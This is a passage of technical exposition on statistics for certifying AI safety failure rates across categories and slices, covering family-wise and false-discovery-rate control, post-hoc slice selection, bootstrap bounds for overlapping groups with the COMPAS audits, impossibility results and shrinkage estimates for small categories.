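This factor is 3.1 for twelve categories and 7.5 for a thousand. In the twelve-category example, the ninth threshold falls from 0.0375 to 0.0121, so the three categories with one failure lose their certificates and six remain. The stricter version can certify fewer categories than Bonferroni. If only one category had no failures, its p-value of 0.0024 would meet the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0042 but not the stricter version's 0.0013. An evaluator who knows nothing about the dependence therefore gains little from this version when there are few categories. Bonferroni and Holm's procedure also need no assumption about dependence, and they give a stronger guarantee.

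### Certifying good categories and flagging bad ones

An evaluator can also use these procedures to flag bad categories. The null hypothesis is then that a category's failure rate is at or below the limit, and the evaluator flags the category if it has too many failures for that to be plausible. A false flag leads to an investigation that will probably find nothing wrong, whereas a false certificate leaves a dangerous category in use and gives nobody a reason to check it again.

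This is a good argument for controlling the family-wise error rate when certifying and the false discovery rate when flagging. Cherian and Candès, whose audits the next section covers, divide the two tasks this way. Benjamini and Hochberg make a similar case for controlling the false discovery rate when screening chemicals as possible drugs. Researchers want as many candidates as possible, but too many false leads would burden the next round of tests.

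A category without a flag has not been shown to be safe. In the twelve-category example, no category is flagged. The one with nine failures would have needed 11 to be flagged without correction, and 14 for the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to flag it as the only category. A category that fails 2% of the time, twice the limit, would reach 14 failures in slightly less than a third of tests. The category with nine failures is neither certified nor flagged, so the evaluator should test it further.

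*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) sets a tolerance for how far a group's results may differ from a reference value, and distinguishes two purposes of flagging. "Violation certification" is a formal finding that the gap exceeds the tolerance, the opposite of a safety certificate. "Sensitivity screening" is an early warning that accepts more false alarms to miss fewer violations.

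In one simulation, Tang and colleagues divided 1,000 observations among 26 groups, or about 38 each, and made half the groups exceed the tolerance. They combined each test with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 5%. The formal test found 19% of the violating groups, and on average 4.4% of its flags were false. The most sensitive screening test found 58% of the violating groups, and on average 15.5% of its flags were false. When all 26 groups were exactly at the tolerance, this screening test wrongly flagged at least one in 90% of simulated audits, compared with 5% for the formal test.

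The screening test's false flags may be acceptable if investigating a flag takes little effort. The formal test would be a poor way to clear groups, since it missed four out of five violations.

Whether a disparity counts as a violation also depends on the tolerance. Tang and colleagues examined how often defendants whom COMPAS labeled high-risk reoffended. With 90% confidence, the rate was at least 2.51 percentage points higher for African-American defendants than for white defendants. This bound shows a violation if the tolerance is one point, but not if it is three.

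### When the looser standard makes sense for certificates

According to Benjamini and Hochberg, family-wise control is important when one wrong inference is likely to make the overall conclusion wrong. Their example is testing several new treatments against a standard one and then choosing one of those that passed. Someone who uses an AI system in only one of the certified categories is in a similar position because they rely on a single certificate.

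The looser standard is easier to defend when there are many categories and errors are minor and reversible. Suppose a company has 1,000 types of customer request and wants to know which an AI system can handle without review. A false certificate means that somewhat more than 1% of customers with that type of request get a poor answer, until complaints reveal the problem. Each type would need 986 prompts without a failure under Bonferroni. Under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, 321 prompts each are enough if 800 types have no failures, because the threshold is then 0.04. If the system's true failure rate is 1% on 200 of the 1,000 types, about eight certificates will be false on average.

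Benjamini and Hochberg also recommend their approach for deciding which of two treatments is better in each of many subgroups of patients. This use is more debatable, because the patients in a wrongly judged subgroup are the ones harmed by the error, and they gain nothing from correct recommendations for other subgroups. The same objection applies to safety certificates for groups of users.

### Padding the list with easy categories

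Suppose an evaluator tests five hard categories, such as types of weapons, against a failure-rate limit of 1% each. If only one category has a low p-value, both Bonferroni and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure require that p-value to be at most 0.01 to certify the category. The evaluator then adds 95 easy categories in which the system never fails. Bonferroni now requires a p-value of at most 0.0005, or 757 prompts without a failure. Under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the hard category ranks 96th of 100 by p-value, where the threshold is 0.048, so 303 prompts without a failure are enough.

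If all five hard categories have a true failure rate of 1% and each is tested with 303 prompts, there is a 22% chance that at least one gets a false certificate. The false discovery rate is still only about 0.25%, because the 95 other certificates are correct.

*False discovery rate control with compound p-values* (2025) quotes a 2001 paper by Finner and Roters that calls this "cheating with FDR". The definition of FDR would even let an evaluator with 19 certificates that are sure to be correct add a twentieth without testing that category, because the false share could never exceed 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure doesn't allow this because its thresholds stop at 0.05. An evaluator may also pad a list unintentionally by including many categories in which modern systems rarely fail.

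The same example shows why controlling the false discovery rate across a whole list doesn't control it among the most severe categories. All five hard categories are bad, so any certificate among them is false, and the false discovery rate among them is 22%. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* proves that a researcher can select the most important discoveries without losing the original guarantee if the choice doesn't depend on the p-values. But the proof assumes that false discoveries are randomly scattered among all the discoveries. This assumption is doubtful for an AI system if the most severe harms are also the hardest to prevent.

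One remedy is to put the severe categories in a separate list, chosen before testing, so that the easy categories can't affect the severe ones' thresholds. In the twelve-category example, suppose the three most severe categories had one, three and nine failures. In their own list, the smallest p-value, 0.0170, is just above the threshold of 0.0167, so none of the three is certified. Eight of the other nine categories are certified.

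Using separate lists often has little downside. Benjamini and Yekutieli describe a study of lead exposure in children with 35 outcomes in three families. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure found nine effects whether it treated the families separately or together, while Hochberg's procedure found six separately and only two together. They add that controlling the false discovery rate in each family usually controls it overall, but this requires large families that contain some real effects. A list of five severe categories may not meet those conditions. With two lists at 5% each, the rate for the combined list could be as high as 10%.

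An evaluator can also use a stricter method for the severe categories. With Bonferroni for the five severe categories and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure for the other 95, 30,700 prompts in total without a failure would certify all 100. Bonferroni for the whole list would take 75,700. Splitting the list this way seems to be the best use of the looser standard in a safety evaluation, as long as the evaluator decides which categories are severe before seeing the results.

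Weighting the errors by severity works less well. In a weighted version of the procedure, each certificate for a severe category, whether false or correct, counts as several ordinary ones. The threshold is 5% times the certified categories' share of the total weight. If each of the five hard categories has a weight of 19, together they weigh as much as the 95 easy ones, but the threshold for the first hard category only falls from 0.048 to 0.030. A weight of 100 lowers it to 0.016, and no weight can lower it below 0.01, the threshold that a separate list of five would give.

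### Bounds for the categories that passed

Besides the certificate, readers may want an upper bound for each certified category. Ordinary 95% bounds aren't enough, because the evaluator reports them only for categories that did well. In 2005, Benjamini and Yekutieli proposed controlling the false coverage rate, which is the expected share of reported bounds that are wrong. The share counts as zero when the evaluator reports no bounds.

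If the evaluator selects *R* of the *K* categories with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, each bound may have an error level of 5% × *R*/*K*. For nine of twelve categories, that level is 3.75%, so each bound needs 96.25% confidence.

| Failures in 600 prompts | Ordinary 95% bound | Bound with a 5% false coverage rate | Bonferroni bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50% | 0.55% | 0.91% |
| 1 | 0.79% | 0.85% | 1.27% |

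All nine bounds are below the 1% limit, so they agree with the nine certificates. The correction gets stronger as the evaluator selects fewer categories. An evaluator who reports only the best category has to use the full Bonferroni correction, since selection has the greatest effect in that case. Like the false discovery rate, the false coverage rate is an average over the reported list, and padding the list can weaken it in the same way.

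### Limiting the number of false certificates

A reader who has seen the list may want to use only part of it. Katsevich and Ramdas (2018), in *Simultaneous High-Probability Bounds on the False Discovery Proportion*, warn that researchers lose the guarantee on the false discovery rate if they enlarge or shorten a list afterwards, or if they run the procedure at several levels and choose the list they like best. *The e-Partitioning Principle of False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) extends the definition to cover several lists at once, but the guarantee still holds only on average.

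*Simultaneous Control of All False Discovery Proportions in Large-Scale Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (Goeman, Meijer and colleagues, 2016) gives an upper bound on the number of false certificates in every possible subset. All of these bounds hold at once with 95% confidence, so the reader can choose any subset after seeing the results. The method uses Simes's test to check whether all the categories in each combination could be bad. The bound for a subset is the largest number of categories it shares with any combination that the test doesn't rule out.

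In the twelve-category example, the test rules out every combination that includes a category with no failures or two categories with one failure each. So, with 95% confidence, at most one of the nine certificates is false. This is much more informative than an average of 5%. With the same confidence, the six certificates for categories with no failures are all correct, and any false one is among the three for categories with one failure. The method doesn't identify which of those three it would be, so a reader who cares about only one of them learns nothing new about it.

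Like the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, this method requires independence or a suitable form of positive dependence. Katsevich and Ramdas offer a simpler formula for independent results. It applies to lists made by taking the categories with the smallest p-values, up to any cutoff. For the *k* smallest at 95% confidence, the number of false certificates is at most

$$2.16\times(1+K\,p_{(k)})$$

rounded down, where *p*₍ₖ₎ is the largest p-value on the list. This gives at most two false certificates among the nine.

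Bounding the share of errors in a particular list requires a shorter list than bounding the average share. Katsevich and Ramdas applied a related formula to a genetic study that had linked 1,460 regions of the genome to the number of platelets in the blood, with a false discovery rate of 10%. To be 95% confident that at most 10% of the list was false, they had to shorten it to 813 regions. For diabetes, the original list had 50 regions, and no list met the stricter standard.

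In *Confidence envelopes for the false discoveries with heterogeneous data*, Périer, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) consider this kind of bound generally preferable to controlling the false discovery rate. They cite a case in which the rate was under control, but individual lists were either empty or had a larger false share than the target. They also develop bounds for count data, such as the number of failures. Standard methods assume that a p-value can take any value between 0 and 1, so they can overestimate the number of false certificates when categories have few prompts. The new bounds use only the p-values that are possible with each category's number of prompts.

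## What if the groups overlap, are very numerous or are chosen after seeing the results?

Most of the methods so far require the evaluator to fix the list of categories before testing. But evaluators often look at the failures first and then describe the slice of prompts that the failures seem to come from, such as questions about medication in Spanish. An ordinary bound on that slice's failure rate is misleading because the evaluator chose the slice for its results.

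### Why the worst-looking slice misleads

Suppose a system fails on exactly 1% of prompts of every kind. An evaluator runs 6,000 prompts and sorts them into 100 slices of 60. There is a 90% chance that at least one slice has three or more failures, an observed rate of at least 5%. The ordinary 95% lower bound for three failures in 60 is 1.4%, so the evaluator would wrongly conclude that this slice has a failure rate above the 1% limit.

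The remaining slices are a bigger danger. If the evaluator sets aside the ten worst-looking slices for repair, the other 90 will typically have about 38 failures in 5,400 prompts, which is an observed rate of 0.70% with an ordinary upper bound of 0.92%. The evaluator would certify that these 90 slices together have a failure rate below 1%, although their true rate is also 1%.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they search a clinical trial for patients whom a treatment harms. León and Anderson (2026), in *Interpretable subgroup identification across survival and generalized-linear outcomes*, point out that selecting a group exaggerates its estimated effect and also distorts the estimate for everybody outside it. The group's boundaries can also be wrong. In simulations with a planted group of harmed patients, rules that picked the group with the strongest effect or the smallest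 group returned groups only 61–77% as large as the planted one. The only rule that returned groups of close to the right size picked the largest group whose effect was within 20% of the strongest.

An ordinary upper bound on the worst-looking slice is less misleading than a lower bound. The largest of the ordinary upper bounds holds for every slice in a fixed list without a correction, even if the slices overlap, as it does for categories. But a long list usually contains some tiny slices, and one with five prompts and no failures has an upper bound of 45%.

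### Bounding every slice that could have been picked

An evaluator can safely choose a slice after seeing the results if the bounds for all the candidate slices hold simultaneously. The correction must cover every slice the evaluator could have picked, including those they would have picked only if the results had been different.

Correcting for a very large number of slices takes fewer extra prompts than it may seem. If each prompt has 18 yes-or-no attributes, the evaluator can define 648 slices using one or two attributes, and about 387 million using any number of them. At a 1% limit, the Bonferroni correction requires 943 prompts without a failure in a slice from the shorter list, and 2,266 in a slice from the longer one. The main obstacle is finding that many prompts, because a slice that fixes all 18 attributes contains, on average, one prompt in 262,144.

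Bonferroni also doesn't account for overlap between slices. León and Anderson account for it by rerunning the search on randomly reweighted copies of the data. The evaluator uses these reruns to estimate how much the search tends to exaggerate the selected group's effect, then subtracts that amount. The method also gives one-sided bounds for the selected group and for everyone outside it. These bounds are accurate in large samples if one candidate group is clearly ahead of the rest, but less reliable if several are nearly tied.

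### Finding slices on one half and testing them on the other

The other remedy is to split the holdout set. The evaluator searches one half in any way they like, such as by reading the failures or training a model to predict them. They then write down each suspicious slice as a rule and apply the rule to the other half. Ordinary bounds are valid on the second half because it wasn't used to choose the slices, and they need a correction only for the few slices tested there.

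For example, an evaluator with 7,200 prompts might find five suspicious slices in the first 3,600, each making up 5% of the prompts. Each slice would have about 180 prompts in the second half. With a Bonferroni correction for five slices, six failures are enough to show that a slice's failure rate is above a 1% limit. A slice with a true failure rate of 5% would reach six failures in 89% of tests. But 180 prompts are too few to certify that a slice is below the limit, because even with no failures the uncorrected upper bound is 1.65%. Splitting the prompts therefore works much better for confirming a problem than for showing that there is none.

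Repeatedly splitting the data that suggested the slice does not replace testing it on fresh data. León and Anderson analyze a rule that accepts a group only if it shows harm in both halves of at least 90% of random splits. They show that this rule is approximately the same as one ordinary test at the 5% level, so with hundreds of candidates, some would pass by chance. They therefore calculate how extreme the most extreme candidate would be by chance and set the threshold accordingly.

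### Bounding overlapping groups with the bootstrap

Cherian and Candès (2024), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, developed a method for bounding many overlapping groups at once. It estimates how large the biggest error among all the groups is likely to be, and then widens every group's bound enough to allow for it. They describe lower bounds on the gap between a group's performance and a target. For upper bounds on failure rates, the basic version works as follows:

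1. For each group, compute the observed failure rate *r̂* and the group's share *ŵ* of the *n* holdout cases.
2. Draw *n* cases from the holdout set at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. This is called a bootstrap sample.
3. For each group, compute the failure rate *r*\* and share *w*\* in the bootstrap sample. Record the largest value of *ŵw*\*(*r̂* − *r*\*) among all the groups.
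4. Repeat the last two steps, for example 500 times. Let *t* be the value that 95% of the recorded maximums do not exceed.
5. Give each group the upper bound

$$\hat r+\frac{t}{\hat w^{2}}$$

Each bootstrap sample differs from the holdout set roughly as the holdout set differs from the population, so the recorded maximums show how far off the worst estimate is likely to be. Overlapping groups need no separate treatment, because when two groups share most of their cases, their estimates rise and fall together across bootstrap samples and the second group adds little to the maximum.

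Without multiplying by the shares, every group would need a margin of 30 percentage points, because the observed rate in a group of three cases can easily be off by that much. But dividing by *ŵ*² in the last step makes the bounds for small groups far too wide. A group with a 10% share gets a margin 100 times that of the whole population, although its sampling error is only about three times as large.

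Cherian and Candès fix this by dividing the quantity in step 3 by *ŵ*<sup>3/2</sup> and multiplying the margin by the same factor. The margin is then proportional to 1/√*ŵ*, like ordinary sampling error. For groups below a minimum share, such as 1%, they use the minimum share in this factor, because otherwise the smallest groups would dominate again. The bounds for these groups are still valid but very wide. Rescaling also makes the bounds for the largest groups somewhat looser.

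### Which collections of groups the method can handle

The method can cover infinitely many groups, but only if the collection of groups has a finite Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of cases from which the groups can pick out every possible subset.

Suppose each group consists of the prompts whose length falls in some interval. For two prompts of different lengths, an interval can contain neither, either one alone, or both. For three prompts, no interval can contain the shortest and the longest without the middle one. Intervals therefore have a VC dimension of 2, although there are infinitely many of them.

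If any set of prompts counts as a group, the VC dimension is infinite. One group then always consists of exactly the observed failures, so the largest error doesn't shrink however many cases the evaluator collects. A group defined by an interval of lengths can't isolate the failures unless they have similar lengths.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives other examples. If each case has *d* numerical attributes, groups defined as all cases on one side of a straight boundary have a VC dimension of *d* + 1, and so do groups defined as all cases within some distance of a central point. Combining several boundaries raises the dimension further.

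### Results for 1,275 intervals

Cherian and Candès tested prediction intervals, which are ranges that should fail to contain the true answer 10% of the time on average. They divided the input variable, which ran from 0 to 5, at steps of 0.1 and treated the inputs between any two of these points as a group, which gives 1,275 overlapping groups. With 95% confidence, the failure rate was at most 19.8% in every group of length 1 and at most 17.0% in every group of length 2.

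In this example, each longer interval is made up of some of the 50 short ones. Its failure rate is a weighted average of theirs, so certifying the 50 short intervals would cover all 1,275 intervals. With Bonferroni and a 1% limit, each short interval would need 688 prompts without a failure, for a total of 34,400. The bootstrap is more useful when the short intervals have too few prompts to certify, because it can still give informative bounds for the longer ones.

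Under the stated conditions, the chance that all the bootstrap bounds are correct approaches 95% as the number of cases grows, but the theorem gives no guarantee for any particular number of cases. Clopper-Pearson bounds with a Bonferroni correction have at least the stated confidence at any sample size, but they waste more of the error allowance than the bootstrap does when groups overlap.

Cherian and Candès checked small-sample performance in a simulation with 55 overlapping intervals. They bounded the average squared prediction error in each interval and certified the interval if its bound was below 0.5. The two right-hand columns show the share of intervals with a true error below 0.5 that the evaluator could certify.

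| Holdout cases | All rescaled bounds correct (target 90%) | Certified with rescaling | Certified without rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84% | 15% | 4% |
| 200 | 81% | 27% | 8% |
| 400 | 84.5% | 43% | 15% |
| 800 | 88.5% | 61% | 26% |
| 1,600 | 88% | 74% | 38% |

With 200 cases, at least one bound was wrong in 19% of the simulated audits, almost twice the intended 10%. Each row is based on 200 audits, so the figures in the second column could be off by about five percentage points. The gap from the intended rate is too large to be chance at 200 cases, but could be chance at 1,600.

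Cherian and Candès also have a version that issues only yes-or-no certificates. In a simulation where every interval was almost exactly at the limit, 17% of audits with 400 cases and 9.5% of audits with 1,600 cases produced at least one false certificate. The target was 10%.

The bootstrap handles rare failures less well than the cases in these simulations. If the holdout set contains no failures, neither does any bootstrap sample, so *t* is zero and the basic version gives every group an upper bound of 0%. In the twelve-category example, the six categories with no failures would also have none in any bootstrap sample. The method therefore suits error rates of 10% better than limits of 1% or 0.1%, for which exact bounds are safer.

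### The COMPAS audits

Cherian and Candès also audited COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Its maker argued that a high-risk label meant the same for every race. Among 2,525 defendants with that label, Cherian and Candès found with 90% confidence that African-American defendants were at least 1.87 percentage points more likely to reoffend than white defendants. This bound needs no correction for multiple comparisons because it covers only one.

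They then compared groups defined by race, sex and age with white defendants as a whole, and computed 90% intervals that hold for all the groups at once. The results supported the company's claim for several African-American groups, but not all. High-risk labels tended to be more accurate for younger men than for white defendants overall.

In a separate audit, Cherian and Candès looked for groups with a false positive rate at least five percentage points above average. A false positive here is a defendant whom COMPAS labeled high-risk but who did not reoffend. They applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to data from 6,781 defendants, with a false discovery rate of 10%, and flagged nearly every group under 25. Among African-American defendants, the high false positive rates were concentrated in the younger groups.

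Cherian and Candès report 58 groups for the audit that computed intervals and 48 for the one that flagged false positive rates. They describe both sets as intersections of race, sex and age but don't explain why the counts differ. One figure caption gives 58 groups for the flagging audit, which conflicts with the 48 in the text.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure requires independence or a suitable form of positive dependence, a condition that overlapping groups could violate. Cherian and Candès prove that pass-or-fail results meet this condition in large samples, however the groups overlap, if the evaluator fixes the target in advance. In tests on census data with 89 groups, the false discovery rate stayed below 5% even when the evaluator had to estimate the target.

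### Uniform bounds for samples of any size

An evaluator who wants a guarantee for samples of any size can use a uniform bound, which allows the same margin of error for every group. Suppose there are *K* groups and *n* test cases, and a group with a known share *w* and failure rate *r* has *k* failures. With confidence 1 − α, every group satisfies

$$w\,r\le\frac{k}{n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

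This combines the union bound with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average can differ from its expected value. The left-hand side is the share of all cases that belong to the group and fail. Dividing by *w*, the group's share of all cases, gives a bound on the group's own failure rate, so halving *w* doubles the margin.

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives a version for infinite collections of groups. For a single fixed system, the VC dimension times the logarithm of *n* replaces ln *K*, apart from constants, so quadrupling the VC dimension roughly doubles the margin.

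These bounds can be very loose. Suppose a slice in the twelve-category example contains 720 of the 7,200 prompts, a 10% share, and has no failures. Its 95% upper bound depends on which other slices the evaluator could have picked and on the method:

| What the evaluator could have picked | Method | Bound for the slice |
|---|---|---|
| Only this slice | Exact | 0.42% |
| Any of 1,275 listed slices | Exact, with Bonferroni | 1.4% |
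| Any of 1,275 listed slices | Uniform margin | 27% |
| Any slice at all with a 10% share | Overall bound divided by share | 3.5% |

The uniform margin does so badly because it doesn't shrink when failures are rare. Sharper uniform bounds exist, but listing the slices and using exact bounds is simpler and works well if the list is finite.

The last row uses the ceiling from the overall failure rate. This ceiling covers every slice with that share, including one that the evaluator built around the observed failures, and is fairly high only because the 7,200 prompts produced 17 failures. With no failures, the overall bound would be 0.042%, and the bound for a slice with a 10% share would be 0.42%, whether the evaluator named the slice in advance or chose it after seeing the results.

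### Why searching for the worst group is hard

Even when the statistics allow a bound over a large collection of groups, finding the worst group may take too much computing. With *d* yes-or-no protected attributes, there are 2<sup>*d*</sup> combinations. Kearns and colleagues note that the number of test cases needed grows only in proportion to *d*, but checking every combination quickly becomes impossible.

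"Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering" uses the term "fairness gerrymandering" for systems that look fair by race and by sex but treat some combinations of the two very differently. To rule this out, it requires that a group's share of the population multiplied by its gap from the average never exceed a tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.1%, a group with a 2% share may differ from the average by up to five percentage points. Some allowance is unavoidable because small groups can't be measured precisely. The paper also excludes arbitrary groups, such as everybody the system gets wrong.

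Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a group with a large gap is essentially the same problem as predicting the system's decisions from the protected attributes. Suppose a system approves half of all applicants, but 70% of a group that makes up 20% of them. It must then approve 45% of everyone else. Someone who guesses "approved" for members of the group and "rejected" for everyone else will be right 58% of the time, which is better than a coin toss. Conversely, any simple rule that predicts the decisions better than chance defines a group with a gap.

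Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can always find such a group in a reasonable time, even if the groups are just combinations of yes-or-no attributes. But ordinary machine learning often succeeds in practice. Kearns and colleagues used simple regression to search for unfair groups in data about communities and crime, with groups defined by weighted combinations of 18 attributes.

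A search that finds a bad group can be convincing once the evaluator confirms the result on fresh data, but a search that finds nothing may have missed the group. The bootstrap has the same difficulty because the evaluator must find the largest error in each of the 500 samples. Cherian and Candès say that their bounds are realistic only for finite lists of groups, although these can be long. An audit with 1,600 cases and 1,275 groups took less than seven seconds on a 2020 laptop.

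### What no method can guarantee

Some guarantees are impossible, however much computing power is available. The main results concern prediction sets, which are ranges of possible answers. For example, a doctor might use a method whose ranges are right for 95% of patients to predict that a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure by 10 to 15 points. Barber and colleagues point out that such a method could still be wrong for every patient under 25.

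Vovk in 2012, and Lei and Wasserman in 2014, showed that no useful method can guarantee 95% coverage for each individual patient without assumptions about the data. If patients' characteristics vary continuously, any method with this guarantee must produce ranges of infinite average length. This is because the data almost never include another patient with exactly the same characteristics, so we can't use them to rule out that a given patient is an exception.

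Barber and colleagues proved that it hardly helps to require 95% only for groups above a certain size. To reach 95% in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients, a method can do essentially no better than to use ranges that are right for 99.5% of all patients. Dividing the overall error of 0.5% by 10% gives the 5% error allowed in each group, which is the same calculation as the ceiling for failure rates.

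These theorems are about how wide a prediction set must be and don't directly apply to the failure rate of a finished system, but a similar argument does. Suppose one system has a 0.24% chance of failing on any prompt, while another always fails on a scattered 0.24% of prompts and never on the rest. If no prompt occurs twice, testing can't tell the two systems apart. But the second has a 2.4% failure rate in any group that makes up 10% of prompts and includes all the ones it fails on. Without further assumptions, a single bound for all groups of that size must therefore be at least 2.4% in nearly all tests, even when the system is the first one. For one untested prompt, the bound would have to be 100%.

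An evaluator can still bound failure rates for groups on a fixed list. Barber and colleagues found that restricting the groups also makes useful prediction sets possible. If the VC dimension of the collection of groups is small enough compared with the number of cases and the minimum share, their method produces prediction sets almost as narrow as the best of the same form. If the VC dimension is more than about twice the number of cases, the impossibility result can apply again.

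### Weaker guarantees that are possible

Later researchers have looked for weaker guarantees that are still useful. Lee and Ren (2025) review several in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*. The simplest approach divides the inputs into fixed bins and guarantees 95% coverage in each, but every bin needs enough data. Gibbs and colleagues extended the guarantee to any finite list of groups. Hore and Barber draw a random point near the new input and give a guarantee that depends on that point, which makes the guarantee harder to interpret.

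Lee and Ren's method limits the average squared error rate over many small neighborhoods of inputs, which gives extra weight to high error rates. If the square root of this average is at most 5%, a randomly chosen neighborhood has at most a 1 in 16 chance of an error rate above 20%. If only the ordinary average were limited to 5%, that chance could be as high as 1 in 4. The guarantee holds in samples of any size and needs no assumptions about how the data are distributed. But it still allows some neighborhoods to have high error rates and doesn't identify them, so it can't replace a certificate for a particular group.

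## Can small categories borrow evidence from others?

A category with 24 tests and no failures has an upper bound of 11.7% on its failure rate. If the same system fails on only 0.5% of prompts in hundreds of other categories, most people would doubt that this category's rate is near 11.7%. Statisticians can quantify that doubt by borrowing evidence from the other categories. The resulting estimates are more accurate on average but least reliable for categories that differ from the rest, which are largely what safety tests exist to find.

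### How shrinkage works

The standard technique, shrinkage, pulls each category's observed rate towards a prediction based on the other categories:

$$\text{estimate}=\gamma\times\text{own rate}+(1-\gamma)\times\text{prediction},\qquad \gamma=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+d}$$

Here *d* is the sampling variance of the category's own observed rate, which falls as the number of tests grows, and σ² is the variance of the true rates around the prediction. The estimate stays close to the category's observed rate when there are many tests, but moves most of the way to the prediction when there are few, unless the true rates vary widely around the prediction.

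In the twelve-category example, the failure counts vary more than chance would explain. The excess suggests that the true rates have a standard deviation of about 0.38 percentage points, so with 600 tests per category, each category's own results get a weight of 79%. The estimate for the category with nine failures falls from 1.5% to 1.23%. A thirteenth category with 24 tests would get a weight of 13% on its own results. These weights depend heavily on the category with nine failures. Without it, the other eleven would look so similar that the weight on their own results would drop to 29%.

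To get an upper bound as well as an estimate, the evaluator needs a prior, which is a probability distribution for the category's failure rate before testing it. For the category with 24 clean tests, suppose the prior is a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 199. Its mean is 0.5%, matching the other categories, and it has as much influence as 200 tests. After 24 tests without a failure, the estimate is 0.45% and the 95% upper bound is

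$$1-0.05^{1/223}=1.33\%$$

This is the bound that 223 clean tests would give on their own, but the evaluator ran only 24. With no tests in the category, the prior would have given a bound of 1.49%, so nearly all the improvement on 11.7% comes from the assumption that this category resembles the others.

### Four methods for evaluating AI systems

Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to medical prediction models in *Model-based metrics*. They expect a sample of a few thousand Americans to include at most a few dozen non-Hispanic African American men aged 39 to 52. Their method fits a statistical model to everyone's risk scores, so the estimate for these men also draws on men of other ages and races. The method needs a numerical score, so it does not directly suit chatbot tests with only pass or fail results.

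Herlihy and colleagues model the error rate with a regression that has a term for each attribute and another for each combination of attributes. A penalty keeps the terms small unless the data support larger ones. The estimate for the six Hispanic women over 80 in their diabetes data can then draw on data from other women, other Hispanic patients and other patients over 80.

*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) borrows across attributes in a similar way and can add results from other customers of the same AI system, who need to share only summary statistics. In a safety test, a bank with few fraud prompts could borrow from other companies' fraud results, which seem a more plausible comparison than its own results on self-harm.

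*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) presents the newest of the four methods. It builds on small area estimation, which survey statisticians developed for places where a large survey reached few people. The evaluator starts with a prediction for every case, such as an AI judge's score, and corrects it using the cases that have real grades. The method then shrinks each category's corrected estimate towards the value a regression predicts for it, and can borrow most from nearby categories in a taxonomy.

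| Work | Test data | Gain over using each group's own data |
|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 5,000 patients sampled from 96,229 hospital admissions | Lower error, mostly in small groups |
| Herlihy and colleagues | 5,000 patients in 32 groups, nearly half with fewer than 25 | Much lower error in small groups, with intervals up to 20% narrower |
| Khodak and colleagues | Census data for 50 states and territories, split by race, sex and age | Typical error halved |
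| Khodak and colleagues | 20 sets of speech recordings, split by sex and age | Error 2 to 3.5 times lower |
| Kawano and colleagues | 34 types of benchmark task, about 27 questions each | Error 28% lower |
| Kawano and colleagues | 63 kinds of chatbot conversation, about 108 ratings each | Error 39% lower |

The table's figures for Kawano and colleagues come from their best-performing version on each dataset. On the benchmark, shrinking the estimates for each task type towards a common average barely helped. Most of the gain came from good outside information, especially how often earlier models had answered each question correctly. When they used a weak predictor without adjusting for its weakness, the error rose from 0.082 to 0.106. An evaluator who has only a list of harms and failure counts should therefore expect a smaller gain than the table shows.

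None of these tests involved failure rates as low as 1%. The smoothing model treats each category's estimate as normally distributed, and Kawano and colleagues note that this approximation is weakest in the smallest categories. At a failure rate of 0.5%, 89% of 24-prompt samples contain no failures, so the estimates are far from normally distributed. A category with no observed failures would have an estimated variance of zero, and the formula would treat its observed rate of 0% as exact. Herlihy and colleagues avoid a similar problem by estimating the variance from all the groups together.

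### Right on average and wrong for the exception

A 95% bound based on shrinkage usually has only average coverage, meaning that 95% of the bounds across all categories are correct, whereas an ordinary 95% bound holds for each category separately. *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (2020) applies average coverage to a fixed list of categories, so the evaluator does not have to assume they were drawn at random. But the errors can still fall mostly on a few categories.

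In the worked case, the bound is never below 1.33%, so it can be too low only for categories whose true rate is higher than that. If the prior describes the categories correctly, 6.9% of them have higher rates. The 5% of bounds that are too low all belong to this group, so about 72% of the group's bounds are too low. For a category with a true failure rate of 5%, the bound would be too low in 99.9% of tests, because it rises above 5% only when at least six of the 24 prompts produce failures.

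Hoff (2022), in *Coverage Properties of Empirical Bayes Intervals*, shows that the problem is general. In one of his examples, the groups' true averages vary as much as the sampling error in each group. A 95% interval then covers the truth 99.4% of the time for a group exactly at the overall average. Coverage falls to 78% for a group two standard deviations from that average, 41% at three and 11% at four. Hoff notes that the outlying groups are probably the ones of greatest concern, such as counties where homes have high levels of radon, a radioactive gas.

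Wolbers, Vázquez Rabuñal and colleagues (2024), in *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups*, measured the effect of shrinkage in simulated drug trials. They ran 1,000 trials in each of six scenarios, and each trial had 1,000 patients and 25 overlapping subgroups. Their preferred method uses a "horseshoe" prior, which shrinks small differences strongly and large ones less. Its overall error was 10–41% lower than that of estimates from each subgroup's own data. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true effect. A subgroup counts as different if its treatment effect was more than about 10% away from the effect in the whole trial.

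| Method | All subgroups | Similar subgroups | Different subgroups | Worst subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own data only | 95% | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Horseshoe shrinkage | 95% | 96% | 89% | 78% |
| Model averaging | 92% | 95% | 77% | 35% |

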